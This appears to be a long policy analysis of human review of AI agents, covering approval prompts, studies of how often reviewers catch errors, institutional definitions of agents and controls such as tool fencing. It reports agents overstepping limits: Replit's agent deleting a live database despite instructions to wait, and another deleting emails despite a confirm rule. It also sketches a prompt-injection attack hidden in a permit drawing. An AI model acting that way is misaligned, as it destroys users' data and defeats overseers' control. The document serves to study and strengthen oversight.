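A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and prioritise potential targets, as long as an operator decides which ones to attack. The directive might not apply to software that compiles a list of targets for officers, because such software may not be part of a weapon, even though its output can influence who dies as much as a missile's guidance system does.

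The Israeli military's reported use of such software has been central to this debate. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine reported that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Its anonymous sources said officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts, who were required to verify targets independently. The US directive does not bind Israel, but applying its definitions here would raise the same problem because, if the report is accurate, a person formally selected each target while the software did so in practice.

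Critics of the distinction between recommending and selecting want rules for decision-support software that reflect how much it influences decisions. Defenders of the distinction reply that an officer who can reject a recommendation remains responsible for the attack, and that the laws of war apply whatever software the officer used. They also warn against treating every database that ranks intelligence as a weapon. The directive's text is compatible with both positions because it requires appropriate human judgment without setting a minimum time or standard for reviewing a target. In SCHUFA, the European court addressed a similar problem by considering how strongly lenders relied on a credit score, but a strike, unlike a credit decision, cannot be appealed afterwards.

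### How far the comparison with software agents goes

A company that designs its coding agent to need an engineer watching it resembles a carmaker that designs for Level 2. In both cases, the design can keep a capable system outside the rules for autonomous ones, and the person may then supervise badly, for example because of automation bias. The later driving rules suggest a remedy that would also work for agents, which is to give supervised systems their own requirements for testing, warnings and incident reports.

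The approval prompt has no equivalent at Level 2. A car keeps moving while its driver looks away, but a coding agent that needs consent stops and waits, so an engineer has time to read the command, check the backup and ask a colleague. In this respect, answering the prompt is closer to selecting a target for a semi-autonomous weapon. An engineer who has turned the prompt off and is watching commands scroll past is more like a Level 2 driver. NHTSA's findings about late braking therefore provide little evidence about how well engineers judge commands at their own pace.

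Driving is also one continuous task, and almost everyone agrees on what attention to it looks like. A camera can check whether a driver is facing the road, but it can't detect that an engineer looking at a command doesn't understand it will delete a customer's records. One engineer may supervise several agents, which in an hour might edit code, answer customers and pay an invoice. Each task calls for different knowledge, so a single measure of engagement for all of them would mean little.

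SAE's levels would be hard to apply for the same reason. They work for driving because the dynamic driving task has a fixed list of parts that a standard can assign to the driver or the system. General-purpose agents have no such list. An agent might draft emails well enough to need no supervision but handle refunds badly enough to need a lot, so a single level for the whole product would be wrong for one of the tasks.

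The weapons directive focuses on one kind of act, selecting and engaging a target, and on who decides to do it. That approach is easier to apply to software agents, because a rule could name the acts that need a human decision. But the directive benefits from a military chain of command, trained operators and officials who can refuse approval, and a small company that installs a coding agent is unlikely to have any of these. The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it would not cover an agent that the US military used to break into computer networks, whether or not a person supervised it.

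## Whether human review reduces the risk

An engineer who has to approve a coding agent's command can read it before it runs. If engineers review these commands carefully, a supervised agent is less dangerous than the same agent running alone, and legislators have a good reason to regulate it more lightly.

### The case that risk rises with autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) oppose building fully autonomous agents and argue that semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk. They examined how the benefits and risks for 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, change as people give an agent more control, and concluded that many of the risks grow. An agent that takes several steps alone can build on an early mistake, and steps that seem safe individually can combine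 into something harmful.

Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and war was averted only because people compared separate warning systems and found the error.

On this argument, lighter rules for supervised agents make sense even if reviewers are imperfect, because any harm the reviewers prevent is a gain. But the evidence is conceptual, since Mitchell and colleagues drew on earlier research, product descriptions and news reports and did not measure how often supervised and unsupervised agents cause harm. They add that the balance depends partly on "the nature of human involvement", which a supervision test may not examine.

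Their scale grades agents by how much of the program's operation the model controls, not by whether a human supervises it. At the top level, the model creates and runs new code, so a coding agent arguably belongs there even if an engineer approves its commands.

The size of the benefit depends on how many harmful actions the reviewer stops:

remaining harm = harm without review × (1 − share of harm the reviewer prevents)

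Lighter rules for systems with human review are much easier to justify if reviewers prevent 90% of the harm than if they prevent 10%.

### How people use approval prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes what users do when they can choose how closely to supervise an agent. The company analyzed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, using software that kept individual conversations private. Some came from Claude Code, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default. Users could switch to automatic approval, or interrupt the agent during a "turn", the period from when it starts work until it stops.

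| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports that interpretation, because people who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less. But many interruptions had little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures don't measure whether users would stop a harmful command in time. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from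 the start than those who gave up earlier.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, so people were less involved where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Anthropic used its own model to classify the calls, and it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true shares are probably lower.

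In its August 2026 announcement about automatic review, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, though they may reject many of those because they are poor rather than dangerous. The difference still suggests that people engage more with a proposal they can understand as a whole. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts.

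### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Approval rates cannot show how many harmful actions reviewers miss, because nobody knows how many were submitted for review. Experimenters can measure how many errors people miss by giving them work that contains known errors.

In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a special test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

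The testers had no production database of their own to lose, and engineers who do might be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the automated check. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which would normally encourage caution. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which is compatible with the result because studying one important change is a different task from answering dozens of routine prompts.

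People did better with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. They also distinguished between these actions. Of 34 people, 30 approved an unrequested call to an airport, but only seven let the assistant post publicly that the user was traveling. Some approvals may have been sensible, since a user might welcome the call.

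For a second group, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, so having fewer prompts did not make them noticeably more careful. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that were referred to them. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

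In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice faults in finished code. Their 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect unfixed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed faults when the checks failed visibly.

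*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 12 employees of a large technology company judged answers from an agent that browses the web. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers compared the agent's usual log with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The new display helped participants find errors faster, but the published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. When they missed an error, the new display raised their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

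| What reviewers had to catch | Reviewers | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly dangerous command | 1,053 paid testers | 14% |
| A hidden defect in code | 36 people who knew basic Python | 39% |
| A wrong answer from a web-browsing agent | 12 technology workers | 54% |
| An action beyond the assigned task | 34 people outside the software industry | 60% |

The tasks differ too much for an average to mean anything. A wrong answer about ticket prices is also much less serious than a deleted database. Still, reviewers missed at least 40% of the problems in every experiment, including those where they had only a few items to check.

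*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested agents that operate websites with "dark patterns", which are designs that trick users, such as a preselected paid extra. Human oversight clearly helped people and agents avoid these tricks, and participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. But participants' attention narrowed to the path the agent had chosen, and they became less aware of the tricks.

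### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias leads reviewers to miss errors because they trust the agent too much. Someone who has seen an agent succeed 50 times may reasonably expect it to succeed again, and so check less. Approval fatigue, by contrast, leads people to click through requests because there have been so many.

Showing reviewers fewer approval prompts should reduce fatigue, but it won't correct misplaced trust. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the decline, but even early on, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

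Trust also seems to return quickly after a failure. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. The result suggests that a recent mistake makes people more alert, but perhaps only until the agent next gets something right.

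Data from real projects show a similar pattern. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests (proposals to add code to a shared project) in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last.

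The code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of quality, but they found that the pull requests had not become smaller and that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The drop in comments fits declining scrutiny, but better code would also need fewer comments.

Reviewing less can be rational when an agent is right 99% of the time and its mistakes are easy to repair, because checking everything would waste effort. In a test of supervision, though, the rare harmful action matters most, and a long run of successes makes the reviewer less likely to notice it.

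### What effective review requires

Reviewers need enough time. In the experiment with hidden defects, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so a longer minimum review would not necessarily have doubled the success rate. But an engineer who has to answer 100 prompts in an hour has 36 seconds for each, including time to understand the task.

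Reviewers also need information about what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt did not explain the action's effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

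Reviewers get the best information from a source other than the agent. During the 1980 false alarm, people could compare separate warning systems. But in an early test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant ordering pizza and side dishes believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the shopping cart when there were only two.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found in interviews that developers sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct. Tests are independent evidence, but they catch only the faults that someone thought to test for, and they may not show how the agent did the work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes reviewing an agent's code from approving its actions, whose effects may never appear in that code. For example, an agent could copy a password file to an outside server and still deliver a working program.

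More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects, but even advanced programmers fixed only 57%, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. An employer should therefore choose reviewers for their understanding of the work rather than their familiarity with the agent.

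The experiments provide little evidence about authority to refuse, because participants could say no without annoying a manager or missing a deadline. Reviewers at work may find it harder to refuse. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that time pressure affected how closely practitioners examined requests. They recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, an engineer who refuses one command to delete a table may soon have to review another that would do the same thing.

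Finally, review has to come before any step that people cannot undo. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) recommend focusing human attention on actions that are consequential, uncertain or hard to reverse, because constantly approving actions leads to fatigue and superficial consent.

Having a person review only the irreversible actions could be practical. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would leave a person eight to review, which would take 80 minutes at ten minutes each. But the model that classified the calls may have made mistakes, and some customers' agents will take many more irreversible actions than average. Companies also disclose little about where they place these checks. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 40 clearly described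 how agents use tools, but only six clearly described when a person or policy could stop them.

### The Replit database deletion

A reviewer can't stop an action if the agent takes it without waiting. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions to wait for human approval. When its user, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, questioned it, the agent replied that it had run unauthorized commands and had been "panicking in response to empty queries," according to a Fortune article quoted by the California Assembly privacy committee's staff.

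The model generated that explanation, and it is not reliable evidence of why the deletion happened. The safeguard failed because it was only an instruction from Lemkin to the model, and the software evidently did not block the command when the model disregarded it. An approval prompt enforced by the surrounding program would have held the command until Lemkin answered. Agents have exceeded their permissions in later cases too. One deleted a safety researcher's emails despite an instruction to "confirm before acting".

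Lemkin's agent was closely supervised on paper, so a scope clause that accepted a written instruction as human oversight could have exempted it on the day it deleted the database. If legislators give credit for human approval, they should count only approval that the agent cannot bypass. Even an enforced approval prompt would have helped only if Lemkin had recognized the command as destructive.

### Whether oversight requirements legitimize flawed systems

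Some critics argue that human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies calling for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies still reassure the public, so agencies can adopt flawed or controversial tools that they might otherwise have had to defend or abandon. When something goes wrong, the blame may fall on the front-line official who was supposed to catch it rather than on those who chose the tool.

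Green wrote about algorithms that inform government decisions, such as risk scores for criminal defendants, not about agents that act through tools. But the argument applies more strongly to a supervision test, because appointing a reviewer can remove duties such as testing and incident reporting, whereas an ordinary oversight requirement at least adds one. A company would gain an exemption as well as public reassurance.

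Shi and DiFranzo describe how detailed logs can make an agent look accountable even if the people it affects cannot stop a harmful action or have it corrected. For example, an employer could keep a complete log of a recruitment agent's work while giving rejected applicants no way to challenge an error.

Defenders of human oversight reply that poor review should be improved. They can point to evidence that design matters. People rejected far more plans than individual commands, noticed visible failures and examined purchases when an agent asked them to. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that companies should design oversight deliberately, with previews of the agent's plan, confirmation before irreversible steps and a way to interrupt. It also recommends that agents use drafts and trial runs where possible. Salerno and colleagues want prompts to show more clearly what an action will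 do and whether it can be reversed. They also warn tool makers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may reflect fatigue.

These proposals are sensible, but some plausible improvements have failed in tests. The clearer display of requirements and assumptions made people more confident but did not help them catch more wrong answers. Letting people write their own rules led them to approve more unrequested actions. So a company cannot assume that a redesigned prompt works just because users like it or feel in control.

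Green's remedy also leaves room for better review. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public scrutiny. Green and defenders of supervision tests therefore disagree largely about the burden of proof. The defenders treat a reviewer as a safeguard unless somebody shows otherwise, while Green would require the organization to show that the reviewer is effective before relying on them.

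### How much protection a scope clause can assume

A scope clause applies to careful and careless reviewers alike, usually before anyone has measured how they perform. The experiments give a rough idea of how much harm those reviewers might prevent. Suppose an agent running alone would take 100 equally harmful actions in a year. A reviewer who caught 14% of them would leave 86, and one who caught 60% would leave 40. Neither figure is a prediction for a particular workplace. If reviewers are better at catching the worst actions, as Yan's participants may have been, review reduces total harm by more than it reduces the number of harmful actions.

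The benefit could also disappear if a company gives the agent more access because someone is reviewing it. Codex, for instance, asks for approval when it needs to go beyond its sandbox. If wider access doubled the number of harmful actions to 200, the reviewer who caught 60% would miss 80, fewer than the original 100. The reviewer who caught 14% would miss 172, making the supervised agent more dangerous than the restricted one without review.

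Legislators can therefore assume that a reviewer reduces risk somewhat if the agent's access stays the same, but not that the reduction is large. The evidence does not support exempting an agent merely because someone approves its actions. It could support lighter duties for specific actions if the software enforces the approval, the reviewer has the time and knowledge to judge the action, and the company has tested how often its reviewers stop a harmful one. A company could test this by occasionally showing reviewers a harmless imitation of a dangerous command, much as Anthropic did, and recording who refuses it.

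Measurements of reviewers' performance would need regular updating, because a reviewer who performs well with ten requests a day may not do so with 100. This makes them better suited to a duty that a regulator can check repeatedly than to a clause that decides once whether the law applies. Even a reviewer who stopped 90% of dangerous commands could let through one that deletes a company's only copy of its customer records.

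## What organizations' own definitions lead them to build

A company that expects its reviewers to miss some dangerous commands can limit the damage with other controls, such as fewer credentials for the agent, action logs and backups. The company's internal policy often determines which of these controls a team must build. If the policy requires them only for "agents", and counts a system as an agent only when nobody reviews its actions, a team could avoid the requirement by naming a reviewer.

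### A university ban that depends on approval

The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* governs shared high-performance computers. It prohibits "autonomous AI workflows", in which an agent repeatedly acts "without individual human approval" until it reaches the user's goal. The policy therefore prohibits a coding agent that edits a program, runs it, reads the result and tries again without a person approving each action. It allows such an agent if the researcher keeps control over what runs.

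The policy is less consistent about which tools count as agentic. Its general definition covers any AI application that can carry out system actions for a user, and does not mention supervision. A later clause treats a coding assistant as agentic only once the user lets it execute commands independently. A coding agent with its approval prompt on therefore meets the general definition but not the later clause. Either way, the ban applies only when the prompt is off.

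The ban applies however tightly a researcher contains an agent. An agent confined to a single folder, with no network access and a cap of ten computing jobs a day, would still be barred from running overnight. But a researcher may use an agent that proposes commands affecting a whole project's storage, as long as the researcher approves each one. Under the policy, that researcher should also review consequential commands, protect credentials and set limits on jobs and file operations "where technically possible". The policy does not require logs or backups for either agent.

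The ban has practical advantages on shared machines, where administrators cannot easily inspect every researcher's containment measures and one runaway agent can slow everybody's work. Safeguards that exist only in prompts, such as telling an agent to wait for permission, do not satisfy the policy. But administrators also cannot easily see whether a user has approved an agent's actions, and they may stop any activity that looks like an unsupervised agent, even before they know what the user intended. In practice, enforcement therefore depends partly on what the agent does to the machines.

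### Policies that mention supervision without relying on it

Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)* defines an agent as a system that pursues a goal by deciding which actions to take and adjusting its next steps to the results. Supervision is not part of the definition. The amount of review depends on how serious a failure could be, where the agent acts, whom it puts at risk, and whether it comes from an unapproved vendor. High-risk and unapproved third-party systems need a formal data risk assessment. Staff can deploy the others after completing a checklist.

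An agent at Stanford needs a new classification if it gains a tool or permission to write data, or if its autonomy changes materially. Turning off a coding agent's approval prompt would probably require a new classification, and so would connecting the agent to a new database, even with the prompt still on. Adding a human reviewer might lower an agent's risk tier, because the tiers take autonomy into account. Even a low-risk agent that works for a department would need narrow access rights, a list of permitted tools and a tested kill switch to shut it down at once.

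Stanford's framework also has gaps. It mainly covers administrative data and high-risk data, so an agent that handles only low-risk research data is out of scope, whether or not anyone supervises it. The people who deploy an agent classify it themselves, and Stanford says the framework is neither a policy nor a mandate.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* defines agentic AI as one or more coordinated agents that pursue goals over long periods "with limited human supervision". The guide's example suggests that limited supervision is not a requirement. It uses a meeting-scheduling tool to illustrate four levels of agentic AI, and a person still makes the decision at the lowest two.

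The guide recommends human confirmation before an agent changes anything in a system, such as sending a message or updating a record, unless the effect is minor and easy to reverse. It says technical constraints "should complement human-in-the-loop controls". It also advises departments to limit the agent's data and tools, keep logs that the agent cannot alter, maintain a kill switch outside the agent, and pause or reassign an agent when the employee responsible for it leaves.

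Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) likewise describes agentic systems as working "with minimal human supervision". In the introduction to the standard, the agency calls for approvals, controls on tools, continuous monitoring, rollback and kill switches for these systems. If a system had to have minimal supervision to count as agentic, a government body could take it outside the agentic guidance by adding the approvals that the guidance recommends. That is a good reason to read the phrase as a description. Even then, the system would still fall under the broader AI standard that the guidance extends.

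FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, uses stronger wording. Its *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes agents as completing tasks "autonomously, without human intervention", but soon adds that they have varying degrees of autonomy and oversight. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's annual oversight report, lists acting without human validation and approval as a risk of agents, which would be odd if every agent lacked approval by definition. Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026), a law firm's summary, changes the phrase to "continuous human intervention", so an agent that pauses for occasional approval would count. A firm that copied FINRA's first sentence into its own policy would exclude that agent from the policy's definition.

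The University of North Georgia's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) avoids this problem by describing agentic AI as acting for a user "often with autonomy and limited human intervention". A supervised agent still qualifies because of the word "often".

Some rules do not depend on the "agent" label and would apply even with an engineer's approval. The University of Minnesota's *Artificial Intelligence* guidance requires a security review whenever a vendor has access to university data, the use changes significantly, or the product changes, including through a new model version. The University of Kansas tells staff not to let agents control active sessions in clinical, personnel, finance or research systems.

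The Governance Institute of Australia (2026), a professional body, considers agents from the point of view of company boards. It provides a readiness checklist and asks how a director could show that an agent's actions were reasonable, lawful and in line with the organization's intent. Naming an approver would be only part of the answer, because the director would also need a record of what the agent did.

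| Organization | Role of supervision | What triggers the main control | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Arizona | Decides whether the ban applies | Repeated action without individual approval | Ban |
| Stanford University | One factor in the risk tier | High risk, or an unapproved vendor | Data risk assessment |
| Government of Canada | Part of the description of agentic AI | An action that changes a system, with an exception for minor, reversible effects | Human confirmation |
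| Digital Transformation Agency | Part of the description of agentic AI | A government body's use of agentic AI | Approvals, tool controls, monitoring and shutdown |
| FINRA | Part of the description, which then allows for varying oversight | None specific to agents | Observations about risks |
| University of Minnesota | None in the review rule | Vendor access to data, a new use or a changed product | Security review |

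Five of the six definitions from Arizona, Stanford, Canada, Australia, FINRA and North Georgia come with some mention of low supervision, but only Arizona clearly bases a rule on it. This sample is too small and too weighted toward universities to show how common supervision tests are in company policies, which are often confidential.

### What companies mean by "agentic"

CSIS's *Lost in Definition*, a March 2026 brief from a think tank in Washington, compares a wider group of industry definitions, including those of Anthropic, Amazon, Google and IBM. It looks for seven features:

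- autonomy;
- reliance on a large language model;
- learning from feedback;
- memory;
- planning;
- collaboration with people or other systems;
- perception of the environment.

Autonomy is the only feature that all the companies require of an agent. In the comparison, this means that a system *can* act autonomously on the basis of guidance, which does not necessarily exclude supervised agents. Osmond and Jego's definition requires minimal human intervention, but they synthesized it from developers' documentation, and it is not any one company's policy.

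Companies also disagree about what autonomy means. IBM and Amazon's cloud division describe agents ranging from simple ones that follow strict rules to ones that learn from past actions. IBM and OpenAI don't count chatbots as agents, while the consulting firm McKinsey seems to consider them rudimentary agents. A buyer who asks for "agentic capabilities" could therefore receive a scripted chatbot or a system with more autonomy than expected.

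CSIS also warns that vendors "sidestep scrutiny" when they market powerful tools as simple assistants. This is close to the claim about supervised agents, since "assistant" suggests that a person is in charge. But the brief gives no example of a vendor avoiding a particular review this way, and vendors have an incentive to try only if the buyer's review depends on the label. Under Minnesota's rule, for instance, an "assistant" with access to university data would get the same review as an "agent".

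### From a changed label to missing controls

Suppose a company's policy defines an agent as an AI system that acts without human review, and requires every agent to have limited permissions, a log of its actions, a tested way to undo them and an incident plan. A team registering a coding agent names an engineer who will approve the agent's commands. The tool is then classified as an assistant, so the policy no longer requires any of the four controls, and the team, which is busy, does not build them.

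This company is hypothetical, and the evidence for each step varies:

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The policy bases a category on missing approval | Arizona's ban | Documented |
| Approval takes the tool out of the category | Arizona allows a coding assistant if the researcher controls execution | Documented as a rule, but not as a way to avoid other duties |
| Permission limits, logging, rollback and incident response are no longer required | Arizona keeps some duties for supervised tools and never required logs or backups | Inferred |
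| The team leaves the controls out | No direct evidence | Inferred |

The Arizona case supports the early steps of the sequence but not the rest. Researchers there remain responsible for whatever an AI tool does through their accounts, and all the university's other security policies still apply. A company with similar general rules might require narrow permissions and backups for every program that can change production data, so giving a program a new label would make little difference to its controls. Companies without such rules are more exposed to a change of label, because their AI policy may be the only document that requires these controls.

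Teams may also build the controls even when the form doesn't require them. An engineer who has lost data before will probably want a backup, and customers and insurers may ask for one too.

Researchers could get better evidence by tracking the same tools at several companies. They could record each tool's permissions, logs and recovery tests before and after the company appoints an approver, then compare companies whose policies use a supervision test with companies whose policies do not. If controls weakened only at the companies with the test, that would support the claim.

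### What public documents disclose about controls

Shi and DiFranzo audited the controls that developers and researchers describe in public, using 46 research papers and 17 other documents, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each control, they recorded whether a document described it clearly, partly or not clearly enough to tell. They counted a general promise to keep a "human in the loop" as partial unless the document made clear when the review took place and which actions it covered. They did not count retrying a failed task as recovery, because the original damage might remain.

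| Feature | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to tools | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or records of actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Limits on the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| Placement of checkpoints | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independence of whoever or whatever checks the work | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

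The rows for checkpoints, independence and recovery each add up to 62 because Shi and DiFranzo judged each feature not applicable to one document.

These documents usually explain what an agent can do, but rarely how anyone would repair a mistake. Only two of the 63 explained recovery in enough detail, though another 38 were rated "partial" because they mentioned it in some way.

The audit covers only public information, so it could miss a bank's excellent rollback procedures if the bank kept them private, perhaps for security reasons. Stanford's framework, for example, advises against disclosing technical details unnecessarily because attackers could use them. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents with enough detail to examine rather than a representative sample, and one person did most of the coding.

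Research papers may omit complaints procedures and backups because they are about something else. That does not fully explain the pattern, because the 17 other documents had a similar gap. Eleven clearly described access to tools, one clearly described where a checkpoint was, and none clearly described recovery. But 17 documents are too few to support firm conclusions about industry practice.

Shi and DiFranzo found that records of actions were easy to find in public documents and checkpoints were hard to find. These figures also do not fit neatly with the idea that supervision tests lead companies to build approvals and neglect logging. If this were common, the pattern might be reversed. But the audit did not compare organizations by how they define agents, so it cannot confirm or refute the idea.

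### Six tactics in a permit office

Some of Safin and Balta's six design tactics still work when a reviewer misses a mistake. Suppose a city planning office uses an agent to process applications for house extensions. The agent reads the form and drawings, compares them with the zoning rules, asks for missing documents, drafts a decision and enters it in the official permit register. A planning officer approves each decision.

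| Tactic | How it works | Use in the permit office |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The workflow always pauses at a fixed step | An officer reviews every decision before the office issues it |
| Escalation | The agent hands over a case when it is unsure or reaches the edge of its task | The agent refers a file to an officer if the form and the drawings give different heights |
| Multi-agent delegation | Another agent takes over a well-defined part of the work | A second agent only calculates floor areas |
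| Tool provisioning | Developers add or remove tools | The agent has no tool for refunding fees or deleting files |
| Tool fencing | A tool rejects certain targets or values | The register accepts changes only to the case that the agent is working on |
| Write staging | Changes stay in a draft until someone or something commits them | A decision is a pending entry that an officer can discard |

Checkpoints and escalation bring a person into the work. Escalation has the added weakness that the agent must detect when it needs help, so an agent that confidently misreads a drawing will not refer the file to anyone. Delegation gives the agents more autonomy, so it needs controls of its own.

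The tactics for limiting agency work differently. An applicant's drawing might contain hidden instructions for the agent to approve a neighbor's application as well, an attack called prompt injection. The officer sees an ordinary summary of the first application and approves it. If the agent then tries to change the neighbor's file, the fenced register tool rejects the change, whatever the model has read and whether or not the officer was paying attention.

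However, a fence does not prevent mistakes in permitted actions. The agent might work in the correct file but recommend a four-meter extension where the limit is three. An automatic comparison with the zoning limit could catch that mistake, but an officer must still judge disputes about whether an extension would spoil the character of a street.

Safin and Balta's second worked example has the same limitation. An agent turns the written conditions of public funding programs into computer rules, which then match applicants with programs. The rules run in a sandbox, so a faulty one cannot reach outside systems. But no person approves each rule, and the sandbox would not prevent one from wrongly classifying a small charity as ineligible.

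Write staging gives people time to discover a mistake. If the permit register has no draft state, the office could add a separate holding area, though this would cause some delay. The protection ends when the office commits the entry. A system that automatically committed all pending decisions after an hour would help little if nobody looked at them first.

Whether the office needs staging depends on which actions count as reversible, and experts disagree about some of them. The designers of Safin and Balta's document-sorting system decided against staging because they considered emails to staff reversible, since a colleague who received the wrong document could correct the error. But IMDA lists sending communications as an example of an irreversible action, along with payments and permanent deletion. Both can be right, because an email to the wrong colleague inside the planning office is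 easy to correct, while an applicant who receives a mistaken approval may hire a builder the same afternoon.

Canada's guide also describes a service agent that is supposed only to draft replies, but in some ticketing systems certain replies automatically mark a case as closed. A reviewer reading the drafts would not notice the closure, because the text looks fine. In the guide's safer version, the agent cannot change a case's status, any attempt to do so pauses the agent and alerts staff, and employees have already tested how to reopen cases. The permit office would need to look for similar hidden links, such as a register entry that automatically sends a letter.

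### Limits set before the agent starts

The permit office also has to decide which limits to set. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes that the person who delegates the work write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, and then revise it after inspecting the results. The agenda has four parts, which the permit office could fill in like this:

- **Purposes:** process complete applications within the legal deadline, and do not trade accuracy for speed.
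- **Authorization boundaries:** handle house extensions only, and never issue penalties.
- **Considerations:** do not put applicants at a disadvantage because they cannot afford an architect.
- **Escalation triggers:** refer a case to an officer if a neighbor objects or the building is historically protected.

An agenda can help managers notice and address patterns that nobody would see in individual cases. For example, the agent might return 40% of hand-drawn plans as incomplete but only 5% of architects' plans. An officer checking one file at a time may find each return reasonable. A manager who compares a month of decisions with the agenda could notice the difference and tell the agent to accept sketches that contain all the required measurements.

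The paper illustrates this with an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Each refusal of a meeting seems justified, but over a week most of the refusals fall on students who need supervision. The researcher had never written down that students should have priority, and notices the omission only by looking at the pattern. Limits set before launch therefore need to be revised repeatedly afterward.

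Written limits alone do not constrain an agent, so the paper also calls for technical containment, such as restricted tools and monitors that return control to a person. Changes to the agenda must reach the agent quickly, and the records must be short enough for someone to inspect. If a high-risk system cannot meet these requirements, the paper recommends postponing its use.

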